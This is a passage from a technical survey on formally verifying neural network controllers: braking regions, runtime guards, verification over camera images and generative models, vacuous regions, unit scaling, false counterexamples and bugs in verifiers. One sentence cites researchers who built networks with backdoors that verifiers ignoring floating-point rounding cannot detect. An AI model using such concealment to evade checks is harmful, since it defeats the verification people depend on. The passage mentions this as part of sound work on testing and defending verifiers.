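Measuring by volume treats every point in the region as equally likely, which is rarely true in operation. In Box B, every point with a gap of more than 58 m fails, but only 30% of those with gaps from 50 to 52 m do. If 90% of real encounters were spread evenly over gaps from 50 to 52 m and the other 10% had gaps of more than 58 m, 37% of encounters would fail, compared with 93% if those proportions were reversed.

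How a car enters the region also matters. A car approaching from farther away enters Box B at a gap of 60 m, where the controller doesn't brake at any speed in the box, so every such trip meets the fault even though only 68% of the points fail.

The percentage also depends on where the user draws the region's edges. If Box B started at a gap of 0 instead of 50 m, the fault would be unchanged, but only 11.7% of the box would fail, because the controller brakes at nearly all the added points. A share of volume is useful for comparing two networks on the same region, but it isn't a failure rate.

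PV can use a realistic distribution instead, if there is a formula for the probability of any box. Such formulas exist when the inputs are independent and each follows a common distribution, and for mixtures of such distributions. For normally distributed inputs that depend on one another, such as speed and gap, Boetius and colleagues add a fixed linear layer in front of the network so that PV can work with independent inputs. The bounds PV proves on the probability of failure hold only for the chosen distribution, which someone has to estimate from traffic data, so a bound computed for motorway traffic doesn't carry over to city traffic.

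### Using verified regions as guards

A computed region can also be useful after the network goes into service. A guard checks each input before the vehicle acts on the network's output. If the input lies in a region where verification succeeded, the vehicle follows the network, and otherwise it uses a simpler backup. Checking whether an input lies in a box takes only two comparisons per input variable, which is far less computation than verification.

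The braking controller meets its requirement between 1.1 and 18.9 m/s. A guard could let the controller act in that range and, outside it, brake whenever the gap is no larger than the stopping distance. If the speed sensor can be off by 0.5 m/s, the guard should take over at a reading of 18.4 m/s, because the true speed may already be 18.9 m/s.

Guards built from boxes intervene more often than necessary. With the boxes that ε-ProVe found for property 2, the backup would take over in 2.53% of the region, although only about 0.75% violates the property. At least 70% of the area where the backup takes over would therefore be a false alarm. The guard could still miss violations, because a box listed as safe may contain some.

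Activation patterns involve the same trade-off. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier too large for them to verify, and tested them on images altered to cause wrong answers. None of the altered images matched the patterns. But each pattern matched only about 40% of the training images of its class, so a guard that accepted only matching images would also reject most ordinary ones.

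Verification-guided shielding, which Corsi, Amir and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the regions to decide when a shield has to run. Before deployment, the method divides the inputs into safe and potentially unsafe regions and merges the potentially unsafe ones into a compact description. The shield checks the network's actions only in those regions, which saves computation. Research connected with SafeSCAD, a project on cars that share control with a driver, applies a similar idea to a network that estimates how attentive the driver is. The car's controller relies more on estimates that pass a verification check and acts more cautiously on the rest.

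A guard relies on its backup to prevent a collision. A collision is already unavoidable everywhere in Box B, so a backup that takes over there can only reduce the impact. The guard has to hand over while the car still has room to stop, and determining when that is again requires a model of the vehicle.

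## Regions for camera images

A box of distances, speeds and angles describes a traffic situation directly, but a network that steers from a camera receives only pixel values. Nobody knows how to write a condition on the scene, such as "the road bends right", as bounds on pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, faced this problem with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They would have had to define the set of all images that look like a runway to write the region over pixels.

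Even for a very simple scene, a box can contain mostly unrealistic images. Suppose two photographs show the same grey road with a dark car, on the left in one and on the right in the other. In the smallest box that contains both photographs, every pixel under either car can range independently from dark to grey. If each car covers 100 pixels, the two extreme shades alone give 2²⁰⁰ patterns. Only four of these show whole cars or an empty road, and the rest are speckle.

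A verifier looks for a violation anywhere in the box of allowed pixel values, so it will usually find one among the images that look like random noise. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, report that when every pixel could take any value in its range, verification always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture.

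Many people test only local robustness, by verifying a tiny box of pixel values around one photograph. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) did this in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, for a robot car that finds the centre of a Lego road in images 112 pixels wide. When each normalised pixel value could change by 0.001, the tool could only bound the centre between pixels 9 and 107. At 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. These bounds guarantee almost nothing, but they may be loose, so they don't prove that the network is unstable. Even tight bounds would cover only that photograph, not bends in general.

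### A classifier inside the network

Cheng and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi as a backup system, which reads a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car. They described the situation with a second, learned network:

1. People label images according to whether the road bends right.
2. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the values in one of the driving network's last layers.
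3. A verifier searches for values of that layer at which the classifier answers "bends right" and the remaining layers suggest steering far left.

The verifier ignores everything before the chosen layer, so the millions of pixels and neurons there add no computation. If no values at that layer violate the property while the classifier accepts them as a right bend, then no image can produce such values, and the property holds for every image that the classifier accepts as a right bend.

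Allowing all possible layer values would make the search too broad, because most combinations never occur on a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. If one neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the query used those limits. The proof assumes that every image on the road keeps the layer within its limits, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. A monitor in the car checks this assumption on each image and raises a warning if a value falls outside the limits, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

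Separate limits on each neuron were often still too loose, so some regions also used the recorded differences between neighbouring neurons as limits. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. Adding the limit on their difference removes 81% of the square that the separate ranges allow.

With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. A counterexample to such a query consists of layer values that may not correspond to any image, so confirming the fault would still require finding an image that produces them.

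#### When the classifier is wrong

The proof covers only the images that the classifier accepts as right bends, so it leaves out any right bend that the classifier wrongly rejects. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a rejection γ and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images that the classifier misses. If the classifier instead accepts a straight road as a bend, the proof only covers more than it needs to.

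The probability 1 − γ can be high even for a poor classifier, because γ is a share of all images. Suppose the road bends right in 10% of images and the classifier misses one bend in twenty. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee has a probability of 99.5%, but 5% of the bends are uncovered. A classifier that always answered "no" would leave the region empty and give a vacuous UNSAT. Its γ would be 10%, so the formula would still give 90%. The share of actual bends that the classifier misses is therefore more useful, and a fair estimate of it requires images outside the training set.

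#### The car in the next lane

For vehicles in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the information bottleneck, a theory that a network turning a large input into a small output discards information the output doesn't need. If the waypoint doesn't depend on the neighbouring car, the last layers may contain no information about that car, in which case no region over those layers can express "a car is in the next lane".

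The classifier may have failed because the network's last layers contain no trace of the car. In that case, the car can't affect the waypoint the network outputs, which would be a fault if the network is supposed to keep out of occupied lanes. One classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, though. An earlier layer would probably retain more of it, but using that layer would leave more of the network for the verifier to analyse.

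### Regions in a generative model

Another approach puts a generative model of the camera in front of the controller network. The model turns a few numbers into an image. Some of these numbers can be physical quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, and the rest are latent variables, which account for other differences between images. Joining the model to the controller gives one network with only these few inputs, and the user can specify a box over them.

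For the taxiing aircraft, Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 simulated runway images, each reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables, so the region has four dimensions instead of 128. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce.

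Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, explain that "all images this generator produces for a car 5 metres ahead" is precise, whereas nobody can define "all images with a car 5 metres ahead". They add that safety on the generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

#### Steering regions with eight latent variables

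*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* presents SEVIN, which uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into latent variables, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. The encoder compressed each 80 × 64 pixel image from a driving simulator to eight numbers.

SEVIN groups the images by steering value, encodes each group and takes the convex hull of the results, the smallest convex shape that contains them. That polytope is the input region. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the decoder and controller together. The study tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, on five specifications. It also repeated the tests with autoencoders trained on images with altered brightness or added motion blur:

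| Steering values in the region | Required output | Clean images | Not proved with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | At most 0 | Holds for both | – |
| Positive | At least 0 | Holds for both | ResNet18 at 50–150% brightness |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | Same range | Holds for both | – |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | Same range | Holds for both | – |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Same range | Holds for both | NvidiaNet at 80–120% and 60–140% brightness and with 3–4 pixel blur; ResNet18 at 50–150% brightness |

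The proofs on clean images took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds each. Checking the first two specifications on boxes of pixels took 3 to 5 seconds. The paper uses "SAT" when a specification holds, the reverse of the usual convention, and "UNSAT" whenever the tool does not prove that it holds, so the five "UNSAT" results may include specifications that hold but were not proved, as well as real violations.

The way SEVIN forms its regions also makes success more likely. The paper's formula builds the right-turn region from images on which the controller itself turns right. If the controller wrongly steered left at a right bend, that image would go into the left-turn region and the test would not detect the fault. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the steering values as recordings from the simulator's autopilot, which would be an independent standard. It matters a great deal which labels the study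 used, although the proofs are not trivial in either case, because the hull also contains points between the recorded images.

The regions probably also leave gaps. Both controllers satisfied the first two specifications, so each would have to output a steering value of exactly zero for any image in both regions. That is very unlikely, so the regions almost certainly don't overlap, and some images of nearly straight road may lie in neither.

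#### From generated images to real ones

A proof over generated images also applies to a real image if the generator can produce an image close to the real one from a point inside the region, and the controller responds to both images in the same way.

To test the first condition, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image their generator can produce. Short distances suggest that the generator covers its training data, but they can't show whether it covers anything missing from that data, such as a skid mark outside the single 200-metre stretch of runway where the images were taken.

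Visual similarity doesn't ensure the second condition. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained two image models for a car that has to climb a hill. The models' pixel errors were almost equal, at 0.0023 and 0.0029. On the first model's images, the controller's actions differed from its actions on the original images by 0.248 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average difference was 0.018 for the second model, which was also trained to reproduce the controller's actions.

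Too much weight on the actions makes the pictures worse, even though the actions still match. The model then fits one controller instead of the camera, so a developer who retrained the controller could no longer rely on the model.

A generator can also produce images that no camera would record. The proof then covers more than it needs to, but a counterexample may be a false alarm, as with pixel boxes.

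### Emergency braking from camera images

The largest recent results concern a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle 20 times a second, using a 32 × 32 image each time, and another sets the brakes. The starting region covers distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, and researchers divide it into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

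Cai and colleagues introduced this benchmark with a generator that has four latent variables. To keep the enclosures tight, they joined several steps into one large network. Their method still left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled the rest and also tried a colour version with an image model of their own:

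| Image model | Verification | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the new proofs for the grey version came from following a cell partway forwards and then working backwards from a collision. In the colour version, 1,822 of the undecided cells were undecided only because they had not yet been analysed.

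The car can brake at 7.93 m/s² at most, so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By a rough count, 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a state from which even full braking can't prevent a crash, so only about 150 to 200 of the cells with counterexamples could reflect a mistake by the networks.

#### Latent variables with a meaning

The grey generator's four latent variables range from −0.01 to 0.01, and nothing connects that range to particular weather or light. Akinwande and colleagues instead gave their colour model a single latent variable, the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A reader can therefore tell that the proof covers sun heights in that range but not fog or rain.

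The proofs allow the sun's height to change at every step, so they cover a sun that jumps between the horizon and the zenith 20 times a second. This makes the proofs stronger than necessary, but a cell could fail solely because of such jumps.

The colour result applies to a car whose distance network is less accurate than the one in the original benchmark. The original network uses attention, which verifiers handle poorly, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler network. The replacement's average distance error was 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for an attention network of the original size. In a separate test with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the larger one. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera, and they trained and tested the model only on simulated frames.

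#### One image for each state

Geng, Li and colleagues removed the latent variables, so their model produces only one image for each physical state. Their bounds on how well a property holds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a generator with latent variables. Part of the improvement comes from proving less, since a proof with one image per state doesn't cover any change in lighting.

Their braking region covers distances from 6 to 8 m, speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s, and ranges for two constants that determine how strongly the car slows. Over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, the car must not hit the vehicle ahead and must finish within 3.5 m of it, so stopping too early also counts as a failure. After 800 seconds of computation, their method left 56% of the region undecided, compared with 87% when they split all the cells evenly.

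A cell can be undecided because it contains both good and bad starting states, or because the bounds are too wide to prove that it is entirely good or entirely bad. The researchers split the first kind of cell along the estimated border between good and bad states. They split the second kind along whichever quantity changes the controller's actions most, because the wide bounds came mainly from the images.

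*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also reduces the work, by checking only a sample of starting states. For each one, it covers all values of the latent variables. The guarantee over starting states is therefore statistical, and the check could miss a small group of bad ones.

### Positions that give the same image

Because a digital image changes in discrete steps, a camera can sometimes move slightly without changing any pixel. The network then receives the same input and gives the same output. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* to replace regions of images with regions of camera positions. They call a set of positions that all produce the same image an image-invariant region.

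They represent the scene as coloured triangles. In their camera model, the image depends only on which pixel each triangle's corners fall in, apart from extra conditions at the edge of the picture. For a corner at sideways position x₀ and distance D in front of a camera at position x, the pixel column is

⌊ l(x₀ − x) / (wD) ⌋,

where l is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel and the brackets mean rounding down. The column stays the same while x moves within an interval of length wD/l. Their drone's camera has a focal length of 35 mm and 49 pixels across 25 mm, so for a corner 10 m away the interval is about 15 cm long. With 1,920 pixels across, it would be less than 4 mm.

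Each corner adds limits on the drone's position, and the invariant region is the set of positions that meet them all. With 100 corners 10 m away, about seven would change pixel column if the drone moved 1 cm sideways, so even a tiny starting region produces many different images.

The algorithm divides the starting region into invariant regions and runs the network once for each. It then moves each region according to the network's command, checks that the region hits nothing on the way, and divides it again at its new position. Nobody has to verify the network itself, so its size and design hardly matter. A second version limits the number of regions by merging those that lead to the same command. Merging adds positions that the drone can't reach, so this version traces each apparent collision back to the start before reporting it.

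Habeeb and colleagues tested this on a drone that follows a road for 9.5 m between obstacles. The starting regions were mostly cubes with 1 cm sides. The merging version settled all 18 cases, proving 11 safe in 3 to 40 minutes each and finding collisions in the other seven. In the most complex scene it ran out of time on one cube, so they shrank it to a quarter of its volume. A related search found collisions in seven scenes where random simulation found none in 30 minutes.

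These proofs need no learned image model, but they hold only for one motionless scene with fixed lighting. They also assume that the drone is a point that moves sideways without turning its camera. A real sensor adds noise, so even two photographs from the same position may not be identical.

### What each method leaves unproved

| Region | The proof covers | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a late layer | Images that the classifier accepts, while the layer stays within its limits | Behaviour on images that the classifier wrongly rejects |
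| Latent variables | Images that the model draws from the region | That real images resemble them and lead to the same actions |
| Image-invariant positions | Every starting position in one modelled scene | Other scenes, other light and sensor noise |

The condition "a car is in the next lane" is difficult for all three methods. The classifier needs only labelled photographs, which can show cars of every kind, but it failed on the Audi network. A generative model needs training images that contain other cars, and the processed SEVIN images show little more than lane markings. Habeeb and colleagues' method could include a car built from triangles, but each shape, colour and position of that car would need a separate run.

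The drone and braking proofs cover whole trips, whereas the Audi and SEVIN proofs cover single decisions. All the trips are simulated, though. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests by other researchers in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. Proving every simulated run safe would not prevent the failures in the other 6.7%, because they come from differences between the simulation and the track.

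## Checking that the region says what was meant

Even a proof about a simple box of speeds and gaps can be worthless, because a correct verifier checks the query as written, which may not be what the user meant. The region may be empty or in the wrong units, a counterexample may be an input that cannot occur, and sometimes the verifier itself is wrong. Quick checks catch most of these problems.

### Empty regions

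Model checking, an older branch of verification that proves properties of hardware and software designs, has the same problem. A standard example is the rule "every request eventually gets a grant", which holds in any design that never receives a request. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending it to more expressive ones. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* explains that a successful check deserves suspicion because the system model or the specification may contain an error, and most tools give the user no example when a property holds.

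In one common definition, a property is vacuous in some part of its formula if replacing that part with anything else leaves the verdict unchanged. For a network, the property has the form "if x is in the region, then the output meets condition Q". The hardest condition to meet is "false", so if the property still holds with "false" in place of Q, the region contains no inputs. Because every output violates "false", the test is to delete the output condition from the query and search for any input in the region.

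The verifier should return SAT. On Box A, it might give a speed of 7 m/s and a gap of 4 m. It returns UNSAT on the box whose gap bounds the user swapped.

Comparing each lower bound with its upper bound is enough to check that a single box isn't empty. Contradictions are harder to spot when a condition links two inputs. Suppose a region allows speeds up to 20 m/s, distances of at least 35 m and a headway below 1.5 seconds. Each limit looks sensible, but a headway of 1.5 seconds at 20 m/s is only 30 m, so the region is empty. If a property covers several regions, each one needs to be checked.

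It also helps to remove some of the limits that define the region. The proof on Box A still holds without the upper limit on speed, because the controller brakes harder as the closing speed rises, so the result covers every speed from 5 m/s upwards. If the query is still UNSAT with every limit removed, either the property is true everywhere or the query contains a mistake, like the mistyped b < 0 from earlier.

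A region can also contain inputs but none that test the property. In Teuber and colleagues' aircraft check, this would happen with a network that always reports "clear of conflict". Checking whether any input in the region leads to a different advisory would detect such a network.

Finally, a region may contain no inputs that the system ever produces. A rough check is to count how many recorded or simulated inputs fall inside it. A count of zero doesn't prove there is a mistake, since a useful region can be tiny, but the user should be able to explain why the count is zero.

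### Feet, metres and scaled inputs

Developers usually scale a network's inputs before training, often by subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Experts think in feet, metres or kilograms, so somebody has to convert their bounds to the same scale as the inputs.

Take a network that receives a patient's weight, and suppose that the training patients average 75 kg with a standard deviation of 15 kg (both figures are invented). A range of 50 to 100 kg becomes

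(50 − 75) / 15 ≈ −1.67 to (100 − 75) / 15 ≈ 1.67.

If the user forgets the conversion and enters 50 and 100, the query covers patients who weigh between 825 and 1,575 kg. That region isn't empty, so the SAT test passes, but the mistake is obvious once the user converts the returned input back to kilograms.

Rounding can shrink a region too. The exact lower bound is −1.6667, and shortening it to −1.66 leaves out everyone between 50 and 50.1 kg. Bounds should therefore be rounded outwards.

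Conditions that link inputs need new coefficients when the inputs are scaled. With the highway networks' divisors of 200 m and 80 m/s, a headway limit of D < 1.5v becomes D′ < 0.6v′. If the 1.5 were left unchanged, the limit would be a headway of 3.75 seconds. If the outputs are scaled as well, limits on them, such as the score of 1,500 in aircraft property 1, need converting in the same way.

### How Vehicle keeps the units together

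In Vehicle, the specification language that Daggitt and colleagues used for the car in a crosswind, users write conditions in ordinary units and a compiler does the conversion. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure at low ones. Every 12 hours, the network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose.

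The safety condition on the network is

c + κD ≤ C_safe,

where c is the current concentration, D is the dose and C_safe is the highest safe concentration. The number κ is the peak rise in concentration per unit of drug. It depends on how quickly a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, but it is fixed for each patient, so the condition is linear. The researchers then used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that this condition prevents an overdose after any number of doses. The proof assumes that each dose reaches its peak before the next one.

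The Vehicle file links the units in three steps:

1. It loads the averages and standard deviations from files that the developers created from the training data.
2. It defines a function that scales a patient's values with those numbers.
3. It defines a combined network, which scales the values and then runs the original network.

Every condition refers to the combined network, so the developers write the region as 50 to 100 kg and 36.5 to 40 °C, and Vehicle converts it for the verifier, Marabou. If they retrain on other patients, they supply new averages and keep the same conditions.

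The file also rules out one kind of empty region by requiring C_safe, which the user supplies separately, to be positive. The allowed concentrations run from 0 to C_safe, so a negative value would leave no patients in the region and make every safety property true. The compiler can check that C_safe is positive without a verifier.

#### Mistakes that Vehicle would not catch

The file has separate type names for scaled and unscaled inputs, but it defines both as lists of five real numbers. The published region uses the name for scaled inputs, although its limits are in clinical units. This is harmless because the conditions use the combined network, but the types would not prevent someone from using the original network by mistake.

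The region may also be too small for real patients. Sirman and colleagues argue that changes in temperature and white cell count don't matter, because the safety condition involves only the concentration. That is true only while both stay within the verified ranges, which start at 36.5 °C and 7,500 cells per microlitre. Many healthy people have lower values, so a recovering patient's values could fall outside the region.

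Sirman and colleagues also had to change the property, because Marabou does not support strict inequalities. A violation of "at most C_safe" is "more than C_safe", which is strict, so they required "less than C_safe" instead. But when the concentration is already at the limit, even a dose of zero fails this requirement. They therefore gave the top 1% of concentrations a separate property, which requires the dose to be below a tiny amount that counts as zero. The proof then applies only if the equipment gives nothing when the network outputs a dose below that amount.

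The definition of total concentration is also narrower than a reader would expect, because it adds up only the doses the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood affects the size of the first dose but is missing from the total, so the theorem as written does not bound the full concentration in a patient who starts with some of the drug in their blood. The same argument could probably be extended to include that initial amount.

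A network that always gave almost no drug would satisfy all of these conditions. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they wanted to demonstrate the method. A useful extra query would test whether the network ever gives a worthwhile dose to a feverish patient with little drug in the blood.

### Counterexamples that are not faults

A SAT result can also mislead. The counterexample may be an input that never occurs, such as the half-present car, or the network's output may be acceptable and the property wrong.

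Sometimes the user can check beforehand that the required answer is right for the whole region. The earlier highway box covers a car at 25 to 30 m/s that is 30 to 50 m behind another car and closing at 5 to 10 m/s. Suppose the property is that the network brakes. As before, both cars can brake at 5 m/s², each is 5 m long, and decisions are a second apart. Even in the mildest case in the box, idling is safe only at distances above 52.5 m. Braking is therefore right throughout the box, and every counterexample is a fault. If the box extended to 60 m, a counterexample at 25 m/s and 55 m could be harmless.

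That kind of calculation isn't possible for images. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found by slightly changing an image's pixels. In one, the changes made a 0 also look like a 6, and the network classified it as a 6. They count this as a false positive because the new label is reasonable.

People can't inspect thousands of images, so the researchers let other networks vote. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of the voters chose it, which meant three of nine networks for handwritten digits and four of thirteen for photographs of objects. They then checked the votes by hand for one network of each kind:

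| Images | Counterexamples | False positives by vote | False positives by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| Objects | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for the digits checked by hand, but its counts come to 11.4%. The voting networks missed more than half of the false positives in both rows and wrongly treated 13 real errors on digits and four on objects as false positives.

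Next, Afzal and colleagues changed the property so that the network could give any label the voters had accepted for the original image. The share of false positives on the digit network fell to 3.2%. The number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, so false positives explain little of that network's poor robustness. But if the voters accept both 1 and 7 for an image, the new property allows the network to call a nearby, clear 1 a 7.

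### Replaying a counterexample

After converting a counterexample to ordinary units, the user should run it through the network again. The organisers of VNN-COMP ignore the output a tool reports and recompute it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which runs networks stored in a standard format. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool still gets its points for a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample does not invalidate another tool's proof.

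The vehicle's own software may give yet another output. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers normally work on a converted copy of the network. They also note that the order of additions affects the result and that a graphics processor may switch between algorithms for the same layer. Some counterexamples from past competition problems may not exist in the running network. The replay should therefore use the software and hardware the vehicle will carry. A tiny difference means the output is very close to its limit, while a large one suggests a mistake in the conversion.

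Replaying the wrong decision in simulation then shows what it leads to. It helps to run the simulation twice, once with the network's action and once with the correct one, because a crash that happens both times was not caused by the network's action. The actions must also mean the same thing in the simulator as in the specification, which they did not at first in the highway study. A replay without a crash doesn't show that the network's action was safe, since the simulated driver ahead may have behaved well.

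### Testing the verifier

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. So (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 is 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) is 1. A verifier that reasons about exact numbers can therefore prove a property that the running network doesn't have. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found such cases, and others who built networks with backdoors that verifiers cannot detect if they ignore rounding.

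A verifier can protect its calculations from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

Wrong answers can have causes other than rounding, so users also need queries whose answer they already know. For example, the braking controller outputs 4 at a point in Box A, where the speed is 6 m/s and the gap is 4 m. A query for b ≤ 4 on Box A must therefore return SAT, and UNSAT would reveal a fault in the region, the scaling or the tool. But many tools will answer this query with a quick search, without running the code that constructs proofs.

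Zhou and colleagues designed their planted counterexamples so that search would miss them. Each one lies close to a corner of its box, and the network misclassifies it only by a small margin, because a clear mistake is easier to find. They trained each network against the results of up to 300 recent searches, because correcting only the latest result often undid earlier corrections. They then ran much stronger searches and discarded 54 of the 260 planted inputs. In the two networks they measured, the planted inputs lay less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, in boxes that extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

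With their splits on units, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten properties that had a planted counterexample. All ten were on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the distance between neighbouring windows always equalled the width of a window. When the windows overlapped, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. A second verifier is a good check only if it doesn't share the relevant code. These two agreed on all nine problems in one of the networks, so comparing their results there would not have revealed the error.

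The 2023 version of Marabou returned 29 false results on networks with other kinds of layers. Its developers suspect the problem is in its connection to an external solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

A benchmark with known answers should include both problems where the property holds and problems where it is violated. Every problem in the 2025 version of this benchmark had a violation (SAT), so it could not catch a tool that reports violations where none exist. In the 2026 version, five tools proved 14 of the 60 problems. α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples in 45, so the planted counterexamples are no longer well hidden from the best tools, and fewer problems can reveal a false proof by those tools.

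Benchmarks without known answers remain risky. On 200 image problems in 2026, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its proofs may all be right, but Marabou's perfect score in 2023 turned out to be the result of a bug.

ACT sensibly checks its computed bounds against the results of running the network on sample inputs. A value outside the bounds proves that they are wrong, even when nobody knows the answer to the query.

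### Covering the intended operating conditions

Safety guidance starts from a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define this domain and show that their data cover it completely and representatively. A collection of separately chosen regions usually falls well short of such coverage.

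In a benchmark from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 sensor values. According to Ladner and colleagues, Collins wants verification to help show certification authorities that a network has no unintended functions. But the benchmark's robustness queries start from randomly chosen test examples and vary only 2 to 16 of the values. Each region is therefore a slice with no volume in the full input space, so no finite number of them can cover the domain.

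A user can check coverage by asking a solver whether any operating condition lies outside all the regions. This query doesn't involve the network, and UNSAT means that the regions cover every operating condition. Suppose the braking controller has to work at closing speeds up to 30 m/s and gaps up to 100 m. Boxes A, B and C together cover 7% of that area, so the query returns SAT. One uncovered point is a speed of 22 m/s with a gap of 45 m. The car needs 48.4 m to stop from that speed, but the controller doesn't brake, and checking only the three boxes would not reveal this failure.

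Some operating conditions don't appear among the inputs. The controller receives only the speed and the gap, so it reacts the same way on a wet road as on a dry one. If the wet road reduces deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the highest speed at which the controller brakes in time falls from 18.9 to 14.9 m/s. Adding boxes over speed and gap cannot cover that case, so the user has to repeat the verification with a longer stopping distance.
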